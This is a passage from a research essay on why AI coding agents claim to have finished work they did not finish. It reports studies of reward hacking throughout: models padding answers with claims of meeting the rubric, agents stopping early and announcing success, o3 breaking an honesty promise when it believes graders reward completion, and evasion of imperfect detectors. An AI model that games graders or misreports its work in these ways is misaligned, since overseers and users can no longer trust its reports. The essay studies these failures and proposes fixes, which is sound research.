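The first two steps need little further support. Tests for bug fixes accept many wrong patches. Most other work has no tests, so developers often use models to grade it, and these make similar mistakes. The third step is less certain and depends on what the grader can see.

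### Graders that read the report

A unit test's result doesn't depend on the agent's report, so for any given piece of work, "done" and "half done" earn the same reward. Confident reports will still accompany most passes, because finished work passes more often, but the updates toward and away from such reports should cancel out over many attempts, as with stated confidence after a patch. Because the tests don't penalize false claims, a model that already makes them can keep making them, but it gets no extra reward for making more.

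The exception is when saying "done" also ends the attempt. Suppose the tests cover only the first half of a task, and developers penalize long attempts. An agent that stops halfway and announces success then gets a higher reward than one that finishes the job. The reward is for stopping early, but training also reinforces the false claim of success because making that claim is how the agent stops.

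A judging model that reads the report can reward the claim itself. Suppose an agent finishes 30% of its tasks, and any grader accepts 95% of finished work. The tests accept 20% of unfinished work whatever the report says. The judge accepts 60% of unfinished work if the report claims that it is complete, and only 10% if the report admits the gap. With these invented figures, the agent's work passes at the following rates:

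| Grader | Agent reports honestly | Agent always claims completion |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that never see the report | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Judge that reads the report | 35.5% | 70.5% |

When the judge grades its work, the agent can double its pass rate without finishing any more tasks. Admitting a gap in the work also makes the agent less likely to pass, so training would discourage honest reports as well as encourage false ones.

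Adding the Brier penalty from RLCR may not help. The proof that honest confidence earns the most assumes that the stated confidence has no effect on the outcome. Suppose the judge's chance of accepting a piece of unfinished work rises with the confidence $q$ that it reads in the report, from 10% when $q$ is 0 to 60% when $q$ is 1:

$$s = 0.1 + 0.5q .$$

The expected RLCR reward, $s^2-(q-s)^2$, then equals $0.2q$. It is highest at $q = 1$, so the model does best by stating 100% confidence, even though the judge will accept the work only 60% of the time. RLCR would therefore not even teach the model to state its true chance of passing.

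*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims of success with the state of the databases they were supposed to change. On tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, agents wrote confident closing messages whether or not their actions had succeeded, and judging models took those messages as evidence of success.

Hiding the agent's closing message would not be enough to make a judge accurate. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, agents signal completion with a database entry and write no closing message. The judges barely beat chance there, with an AUROC of 0.54 at best, because they treated longer and more complicated series of actions as a sign of success.

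Confident wording doesn't fool every judge. Yang and colleagues mention an experiment in which a fixed persuasive response, with no information about the task, won less than 1% of comparisons on a benchmark that uses a model as judge. A confident report probably helps most when the work could plausibly be complete.

### False claims during training

The fourth step is the effect of training on such a judge's grades, a concern that predates coding agents. Smyth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing their evaluators without a matching gain in correctness.

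Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *OPD Before RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train small open models to answer scientific questions. A judging model scored each answer against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. Before the reinforcement learning, they prepared the models in one of two ways. Some models imitated answers that a larger model had written while seeing the rubric. Others wrote their own answers and learned to match the larger model's choice of each next word.

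The judge and the later training were the same for both. After 600 steps, Wang and colleagues searched the answers for phrases that claimed correctness or mentioned the rubric. They then had the judge regrade the flagged answers, this time telling it to give no credit for such claims alone.

| Preparation | Answers with such claims | Average score | Average score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
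| Imitating finished answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Learning from word-by-word guidance | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. A model that had imitated finished answers wrote that its response presented each part of the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this response a perfect score of 1.000. A model from the other group wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

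Such claims became more common as training went on, and about half of the first group's score depended on them. This supports the second, third and fourth steps of Greenblatt's argument, at least for small models and one kind of judge. The flawed judge had almost no such effect on the second group, so it was not enough by itself to teach these claims. What a model learned to exploit probably depended on what it already tended to write, as with the trigger words of Egashira and colleagues. The first group may have picked up the habit that the judge rewarded by imitating answers that the larger model had written to satisfy a rubric.

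Yang and colleagues describe a similar result from Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what a computer would return when an agent uses a tool. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised the scores the judge gave them without making them more accurate.

Large commercial models are harder to study because outsiders can't see how developers graded them. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research had access to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capability-only training run, with no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model's behaviour depended on what it believed a grader would reward.

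They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
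|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. Before reading any documents, it had broken the promise close to 87% of the time, so by default it behaved much as it did when it believed graders reward completion. But when it believed graders reward honesty, it kept the promise more often than the early version did. Sensitivity to graders can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on what it expects them to reward.

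This experiment changed the model's beliefs about the grader but not the quality of the graders used in training. It shows that reinforcement learning can make a model attend to graders, but it doesn't show that weak graders made o3 dishonest. Breaking a promise to finish a task also differs from falsely reporting that the task is finished.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI can inspect those graders, so its explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess.

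There is less evidence for the fifth step, that the habit carries over from training to use. Wang and colleagues saw the false claims in answers to the same kind of question they had used in training. The studies of agents at work show the behaviour but don't trace it to particular graders. Yang and colleagues therefore say that current rewards may favour completion over faithful reporting, but that this hypothesis still needs testing.

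### Other explanations

Some false reports are probably honest mistakes. The agent that tested its plugin with a mock client may not have realized that the real program would behave differently. Passing an agent's own tests is only weak evidence that code will pass hidden tests, so even a careful agent will often be wrong about its code.

Limited ability is a less convincing explanation when an agent only has to report what it did. Each agent in OverclaimBench had access to a record of which files it had opened, although a model can still lose track of a long list. If that were the main problem, more capable models should report more accurately, but Smyth and colleagues found no such trend among the incomplete reviews within either the Claude or the GPT family.

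Greenblatt also found that an agent that had reported success would typically admit the work was incomplete as soon as he asked if it had followed all the instructions. So the agent could recognize the gap, even if it had not done so when it wrote the report. But the question is itself a hint that something is wrong, and Greenblatt once saw an agent become convinced that there was an issue, when there was none, because it had been asked to look for issues. The admissions would be stronger evidence that agents can recognize incomplete work if agents also reliably answered "yes" to the same question when they had completed the task.

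Limits on length could explain why agents stop early. Some training setups may fail an attempt that runs out of room in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of room. Opus 4.6, whose window is five times as large, left fewer tasks badly incomplete, but it still tended to stop well short of the limit. In OverclaimBench, all the files fitted into every model's window, so lack of room did not force the agents to skip any. A length limit or penalty also only gives an agent a reason to stop, and the agent could still report that it had stopped early.

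The evidence on task difficulty is mixed. Greenblatt sees most of the problem on hard tasks, and Smyth and colleagues point out that METR found more cheating on its hardest ones. Yet Advani found that false success was more common on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration. Difficulty may matter less than how much effort the work takes compared with claiming to have done it. Opening every file in a long list, for example, is easy but takes much more effort than saying the files were opened.

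Researchers also disagree about whether the model has learned to pursue a grader's approval, adapting its behaviour to what it thinks the grader wants, or has learned a fixed habit of writing confident reports. Greenblatt suspects it is more a jumble of habits that worked in training than a single aim. A model that recites that its answer "meets the rubric criteria" seems to be acting from habit, while the late version of o3 changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed. Weak grading could produce either tendency, so knowing which one a model has would not show whether weak grading caused it. Knowing this would still affect the remedy, because telling a model that graders now reward honesty might change approval-seeking but probably not a fixed habit.

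Smyth and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require any wrong verdicts. The training tasks may have been short enough that the model always did the work it reported. Doing the work and claiming to have done it would then always have occurred together, so even a perfect grader could not have taught the model which of the two mattered. The difference would show only later, when a user asked for something long and tedious. In Hogarth's terms, this is case C, where the learning setting leaves out part of the target setting.

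This explanation and Greenblatt's predict different training records. If graders rewarded false reports, developers should find such reports among the accepted attempts, and they should become more common as training goes on, as they did for Wang and colleagues. If claims of success in training always matched actual success, the training attempts should contain almost no false reports, even if many appear when the model is in use. Developers who keep their training attempts could check this. The remedies also differ, because a more accurate grader would not help on tasks where the training attempts contain no false claims of success.

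OpenAI's remedy for o3 was to train it on impossible tasks and reward it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Without results for the same models trained in other ways, this doesn't show that the remedy failed. It may have taught them to admit when a task is impossible, but not when they skipped part of a possible one.

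## Ways to make the feedback kinder

The right repair depends on what is wrong with the grader. If its errors are random, developers can keep the grader and correct the score. If its tests miss mistakes, developers need better tests. If nobody checks the agent's report, they need to grade the report too. All of these repairs require information about correctness from a source other than the grader's verdicts, and such information is usually scarce.

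### Correcting the score

Suppose developers know their grader's false-positive rate $a$ and false-negative rate $b$. They can then change the score so that the errors cancel out on average. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, call this a surrogate scoring rule. It works with any proper scoring rule. For the Brier score, let $S(q,1)=(1-q)^2$ be the penalty for stating confidence $q$ in a correct answer and $S(q,0)=q^2$ the penalty for a wrong one. The surrogate score is

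$$\frac{(1-a)\,S(q,1)-b\,S(q,0)}{1-a-b}\ \text{ after a pass, and }\ \frac{(1-b)\,S(q,0)-a\,S(q,1)}{1-a-b}\ \text{ after a fail.}$$

The test suite from earlier accepts 30% of wrong patches and rejects 5% of correct ones, so a patch with a 40% chance of being correct has a 56% chance of passing.

| Stated confidence | Score after a pass | Score after a fail | Average, corrected | Average, uncorrected |
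|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.375 | 0.068 | **0.240** | 0.272 |
| 56% | 0.184 | 0.369 | 0.266 | **0.246** |

Lower is better, so the ordinary Brier score favours 56% and the corrected one favours the honest 40%. If the patch is correct, it passes 95% of the time, and an agent that says 40% gets an average corrected score of $0.95 \times 0.375 + 0.05 \times 0.068 = 0.36$. This equals the $(1-0.4)^2$ penalty it would get from a perfect grader. The average corrected score also matches the perfect grader's penalty if the patch is wrong.

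In RLCR, developers would have to correct the pass/fail part of the reward too. If they corrected only the Brier penalty, then at these error rates a deliberately wrong patch with 0% confidence would earn more than an honest attempt with less than a 35% chance of success.

The correction needs good estimates of both rates. If developers use estimates $\hat a$ and $\hat b$, a patch with a chance $s$ of passing gets its best score at a confidence of

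$$q = \frac{s-\hat a}{1-\hat a-\hat b}.$$

If developers know that $a$ is 30% but think that $b$ is 25% when it is actually 5%, they would teach the agent to say 58% for the patch above, which is slightly worse than making no correction.

The correction also adds noise. It multiplies the difference between the scores for a pass and a fail by $1/(1-a-b)$, which is about 1.5 for this test suite. If $1-a-b$ is 0.1, the multiplier is 10, and averaging out the noise takes roughly 100 times as many verdicts as with a perfect grader. If $1-a-b$ is zero, the verdicts carry no information about correctness, and the formula divides by zero.

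More seriously, the formula assumes that the chance of a verifier error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose the agent finds a wrong answer that always passes and states 100% confidence in it. Under the corrected RLCR reward, this earns 1.15, while a patch that is certain to be correct earns only 1 on average. Without the correction, the two would earn 1 and 0.90, so the correction increases the exploit's advantage from 0.10 to 0.15.

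Ordinary differences between tasks also cause trouble. In an earlier example, the tests for date parsing accepted 5% of wrong patches and the tests for exporting tables accepted 60%. If developers corrected both with the average rate, the model would learn to say 57% for a parsing patch with a 70% chance of being correct and 72% for an export patch with a 50% chance, so it would still rank them in the wrong order. Using separate rates would fix this, but developers would have to measure each one.

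Most of the evidence for surrogate scores comes from human forecasters. Liu and Chen found that the scores ranked people's reports much as scores based on the true outcomes did. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) used them to award monthly prizes for predicting which social science findings would replicate, because researchers would repeat only a small fraction of the studies.

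The closest evidence for language models comes from corrections to the pass/fail reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates one pair of error rates from a small labelled set and applies it to the rest of the training data. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, such corrections improved accuracy by about 1 to 3 percentage points with real answer checkers, and by up to 6.7 points with reward models. They failed when the wrong answer keys came from the model's own mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates. No study in the survey had tested them against an error that the model could exploit. These trials measured how well models solved tasks, not how well they judged their answers.

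### Training agents to write better tests

Correcting the score improves the average but gives the agent no new evidence about a particular patch. Much of the agent's evidence about a patch comes from its own tests, which are often poor. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter coding model to write better tests. They used 230 SWE-bench Verified tasks for training and kept the other 270 for evaluation.

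One method that needs no training is to run the agent's bug-reproduction script once with the patch and once without it, and give the patch no credit if the script passes both times. A search guided by this check and the project's existing tests solved 52.8% of all 500 tasks, compared with 46.8% for eight separate attempts that used about twice as many steps. Without the unpatched run, the search solved only 47.4%. Asking the agent to review its own patch did little, since 78% to 85% of these reviews changed no code.

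The researchers then trained the model on records of earlier attempts, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded its tests as well as its patches:

1. The agent writes a patch and a test for it.
2. The training software makes subtly different variants of the patch, some by fixed rules and some with another language model.
3. The hidden tests grade these variants and the agent's other attempts at the same task. Those that fail become known-wrong patches.
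4. The agent's test scores the share of known-wrong patches that it rejects, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it rejects them all.
5. The agent loses 0.5 if its test accepts its own patch and the hidden tests reject it, or 0.25 if its test rejects a patch that they accept.

A crash doesn't count as a rejection, so the test has to detect a wrong result. Passing the hidden tests earns 3 points. The rest of the reward can vary by at most 2.6 points, so a passing patch with a poor test still earns more than a failing patch with an excellent one.

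On its own, the penalty for disagreement makes accepting a patch worthwhile only if the patch has more than a two-thirds chance of passing, so it resembles a reward with a single confidence threshold. The penalty is also rather mild, because under the published formula a test that rejects everything would still score 1.25 out of 1.5 when the agent's patch is correct. Training did not push the tests toward rejecting everything, since they accepted more correct patches than before.

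In the next table, verifier precision is the share of correct patches among those the agent's test accepts. Each model's tests ran on the same set of patches, which came from several sources.

| Training | Tasks solved | Verifier precision | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 23.5% | 30.0% | 68.0% |
| Earlier attempts | 35.2% | 26.8% | 27.0% | 72.0% |
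| Then rewards for passing only | 39.6% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 74.0% |
| Then rewards for patches and tests | **43.0%** | **41.7%** | **12.6%** | **80.0%** |

A reward for tests raised precision from 26.8% to 41.7% and more than halved the share of wrong patches accepted. The published rates imply that only about one patch in ten in the collection was correct, which kept precision low. If half had been correct, the same tests would have had a precision of about 86%.

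The collection contained patches by other systems, which don't share the agent's misreadings of a task. But the agent's tests also helped choose among its own patches. For tasks where at least one of its eight patches was correct, choosing at random would have picked a correct one about 59% of the time. The tests picked a correct one 75% of the time before reinforcement learning and 83% afterwards.

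The known-wrong patches were essential. When Mohsin and colleagues removed them from the reward, precision fell to 29.5%. But part of the improvement came simply from the agent learning to write assertions, the statements that make a test fail if a result is wrong. Its median test contained none before reinforcement learning and 11 afterwards. A stronger agent that already writes real checks might gain less.

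The tests were also best at catching the kinds of mistake used in training. They rejected 91% of variants made with rules seen in training, 84% of those made with new rules, and 74% of wrong patches from independent systems. On SWE-Bench Pro, precision rose only from 21.0% to 24.7%.

Throughout this training, the hidden tests defined what counted as correct. In the Django task about database passwords, the hidden tests accept patches that fail on a numeric password. If the agent made that mistake and wrote a test that caught it, it would lose 0.25 in reward for disagreeing with the hidden tests, even though its own test was better. The method can make the agent's tests agree more closely with the hidden tests, but it can't make them more accurate than the hidden tests.

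Developers therefore also have to improve the hidden tests, for instance with the deliberately wrong patches that *SWE-ABS* used, and they can start with the worst tests. Gupta and Joshi report that sampling 16 answers per task predicted where weak tests would reward wrong code during training, and that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the problem. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers had a judging model examine every patch that passed and gave no reward to those that had exploited the grader. Other judges looked for gaps in the tests and for hidden tests that required something the task never mentioned.

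### Grading the report separately

Even excellent tests don't check what the agent says it did. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes a task in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips before it had permission, and the tool blocked the delivery. In one attempt the agent admitted the failure, and in another it claimed to have delivered the clips. Both attempts earned the full reward because the verifier checked only the final state, not the record of the run.

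Yang and colleagues recommend that graders score the task and the report separately. To test such a grader, they suggest that developers write three reports of the same work, one overstated, one faithful and one too hesitant. Only the reporting score should differ among the three.

An agent's claims about its actions are the easiest to check, provided the agent can't alter the evidence. In *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026), software outside the agent's reach records and cryptographically signs every command, so any later change to the record is detectable. The verifier computes the reward from this record and the final state, without reading the agent's account of its steps.

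In one of Ghosh's tasks, the agent must write a small library that sorts version numbers, then report the result of its last test run. Every correct library fails one of the 17 visible tests, because the data in that test contradict the written rules. The honest report is therefore "failed". The verifier checks the report against the signed record and also reruns the tests.

Before releasing a task, Ghosh runs it with honest solutions, which must score 1, and scripted cheats, which must score 0. The cheats for this task include claiming a pass without running the tests and creating a fake test program that prints a passing result. Checks like these found several holes in earlier versions of the grader.

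Claude Opus 5.5 passed this task in all 16 runs. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, failed all three of its runs on an earlier version, but in two of them it truthfully reported that the tests had failed. An all-or-nothing reward would give those two runs the same score as if the reports had been false. Developers who want honest reports need to reward honest reporting separately, which Ghosh's graders allow. Nobody has yet shown what training on these tasks does to a model. The verifier also checks only a few lines in a fixed format, so it would miss a false claim elsewhere in the report.

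OpenAI's confession training, introduced in December 2025, covers a wider range of claims. After answering, the model writes a second output that lists what the instructions required, whether the answer met each requirement, and anything it was unsure about. A judging model rewards this confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the answer's reward, so a model that cheated can keep that reward and earn more by admitting it.

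*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn this second reward, even from a weak judge. Suppose a false confession fools the judge half the time. Telling the truth still earns more reward on average if the judge recognizes an honest confession more than half the time, and a specific admission of failure is fairly easy to verify.

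One test of this used a judge that was bad at counting words. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge became worse at noticing broken rules in the answers. The model's confessions about such failures still became almost 100% accurate, even though the same judge graded them.

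Confession training also made models more likely to admit bad behaviour on most tests that differed from the training tasks. It works less well when the model fails because it is confused. An agent that believes moving Django's cutoff to 50 is the right fix has nothing to confess. Confessions therefore address knowingly false claims of success more directly than overconfidence. They also leave the original report unchanged, so users benefit only if someone shows them the confession or acts on it.

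A third kind of reward encourages the model to say when it can't solve a task, but such a reward is easy to set badly. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model answering school mathematics problems earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and lost $\lambda$ for a wrong answer. It was right about 70% of the time, so at $\lambda = 2.34$ answering everything would score the same on average as declining everything. With a penalty a quarter of that size, it declined only 1% to 3% of new problems. With a penalty four times as large, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

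At the larger penalty, answering is still the better choice if the chance of being right is above 90%. But the model had learned to give up on every problem instead of recognizing which ones were hard. Milder incentives can work better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

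Developers can also require a model to explain why it declines a question. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. On the unanswerable ones, they rewarded it for declining and for identifying the missing information. It became better at both while still doing well on answerable questions. This method requires questions that developers know to be unanswerable, because otherwise a model could earn the reward by calling every hard task impossible.

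Yang and colleagues warn that if developers penalize false claims whenever a detector finds one, agents may learn to evade an imperfect detector. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show more generally that penalizing only detected misbehaviour can favour better-concealed misbehaviour.

### Estimating error rates by audit

The error rates needed to correct a score must be measured with a more trusted check, such as careful human review. People can review only a small sample, so the choice of attempts matters. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

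Suppose developers draw 200 of the model's current patches at random, and reviewers decide which are correct.

| Reviewers' judgement | Tests accept | Tests reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| Wrong | 24 | 56 | 80 |

The estimated false-positive rate is 24/80, or 30%, and the estimated false-negative rate is 6/120, or 5%. The 95% Wilson intervals, which are standard for proportions in small samples, are 21% to 41% for the false-positive rate and 2% to 10% for the false-negative rate. The false-positive interval is wide because the sample contains only 80 wrong patches. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many reviews.

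In this example, a patch has a 40% chance of being correct, and developers correct the score using a false-positive rate of 30%. If the true rate is 41%, the model learns to report 50%, compared with 63% without the correction. If the true rate is 21%, it learns to report 32%, compared with 51%. The correction brings the report closer to 40% in both cases, so even a fairly small audit is useful here.

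Developers could instead review 100 patches that passed and 100 that failed, but they must then take account of how common each group is. Suppose 69% of all patches pass. Reviewers find that 17 of the 100 passing patches are wrong and 10 of the 100 failing ones are correct. Of the 107 wrong patches in this sample, the tests accepted 17, which suggests a false-positive rate of 16%. But passing patches are more than twice as common as failing ones. With the right weights, the rate is

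$$\frac{0.69 \times 0.17}{0.69 \times 0.17 + 0.31 \times 0.90} = 30\%.$$

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to select each case with a known probability and weight it by the inverse of that probability.

Overall accuracy can't replace the two separate rates. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, a judge that accepts nearly everything looks accurate when most answers are correct. If 90% of answers are correct and a judge accepts 95% of them at random, it is right 86% of the time, even though its verdicts give no information about which answers are correct.

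Once developers know the rates, they can estimate how many answers are really correct from the share $P$ that pass, using a formula that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes:

$$\text{share correct} = \frac{P-a}{1-a-b}.$$

In the audited sample, 69% of patches passed, and correcting for the tests' error rates gives the right answer, that 60% were correct. Suppose that after more training 82% pass. With the old error rates, 80% of the patches would be correct. But if the model has learned to exploit the tests and the false-positive rate has risen to 55%, only about 68% are correct. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) argues that, in general, a larger audit narrows the uncertainty but can't make up for audited cases that differ from the ones developers care about.

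No formula helps if the grader never detects faults. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic judge flagged no defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23.

Liu and Chen also show how to estimate error rates without any review, from how often one, two or three forecasters give a particular answer. The method only works if the forecasters' errors are independent, because when several make the same mistake, their agreement makes it look correct. Independent errors are unlikely for AI judges. Gupta and Joshi mention a study in which nine leading judging models were worth only about two independent votes.

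A second set of stronger tests is cheaper than human review and can run on far more attempts. If developers never use it for rewards, a growing gap between the pass rates on the two sets suggests that the model is learning to pass the training tests without doing better work. The second set is no longer an independent check once developers train on it.

### Training confidence on audited work

Developers could also use trusted checks as training outcomes. Liu and colleagues faced a similar problem with their forecasters, who had little reason to think carefully about studies that nobody would repeat. Their solution was to choose the studies to repeat at random and multiply each payoff by the inverse of the study's chance of being chosen. If every study has a 5% chance, forecasts about the chosen ones count 20 times as much, and forecasters do best by being honest about all of them.

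The same method could train an agent's confidence. Test results would determine the reward for every patch, but only audited patches would affect the reward for confidence. This doesn't require knowing the grader's error rates, and it works even if the agent has found an exploit, as long as the auditors can recognize the result as wrong. In the trials where a correct grader replaced the flawed one in one training step out of ten, training confidence on all the verdicts would have made it far too high. Training it only on the correct grader's verdicts should produce 50% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being correct.

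The drawback is noise, since most attempts would give no feedback on confidence. Developers could reduce it by scoring every attempt on its test verdict $z$ and using the audits only to correct that score. If a share $\pi$ of attempts get an audit, the penalty for an audited attempt with true outcome $c$ would be

$$S(q,z)+\frac{S(q,c)-S(q,z)}{\pi},$$

and for the rest it would be $S(q,z)$. On average this equals $S(q,c)$, and audits change the score only where the tests were wrong. The changes can be large, however. With a 5% audit rate, a wrong patch that passed with 90% confidence gets a penalty of 0.01 if nobody audits it and 16.01 if somebody does. Such rare, large penalties might make training unstable.

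Human reviewers also couldn't audit 5% of a large training run, which would mean 265,000 reviews for DeepSeek's 5.3 million answers. Most of the audits would have to use stronger tests, with people checking a sample of those audits. A few hundred human reviews might still be enough to rescale a finished model's confidence, as 100 tasks were for GPT-5.2-Codex, but rescaling would not improve its discrimination.

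Human judgements aren't a perfect standard either, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected many human patches that their own projects had merged. If developers want a model's confidence to mean the chance that a maintainer would merge a patch, they will need more than one reviewer for each patch.
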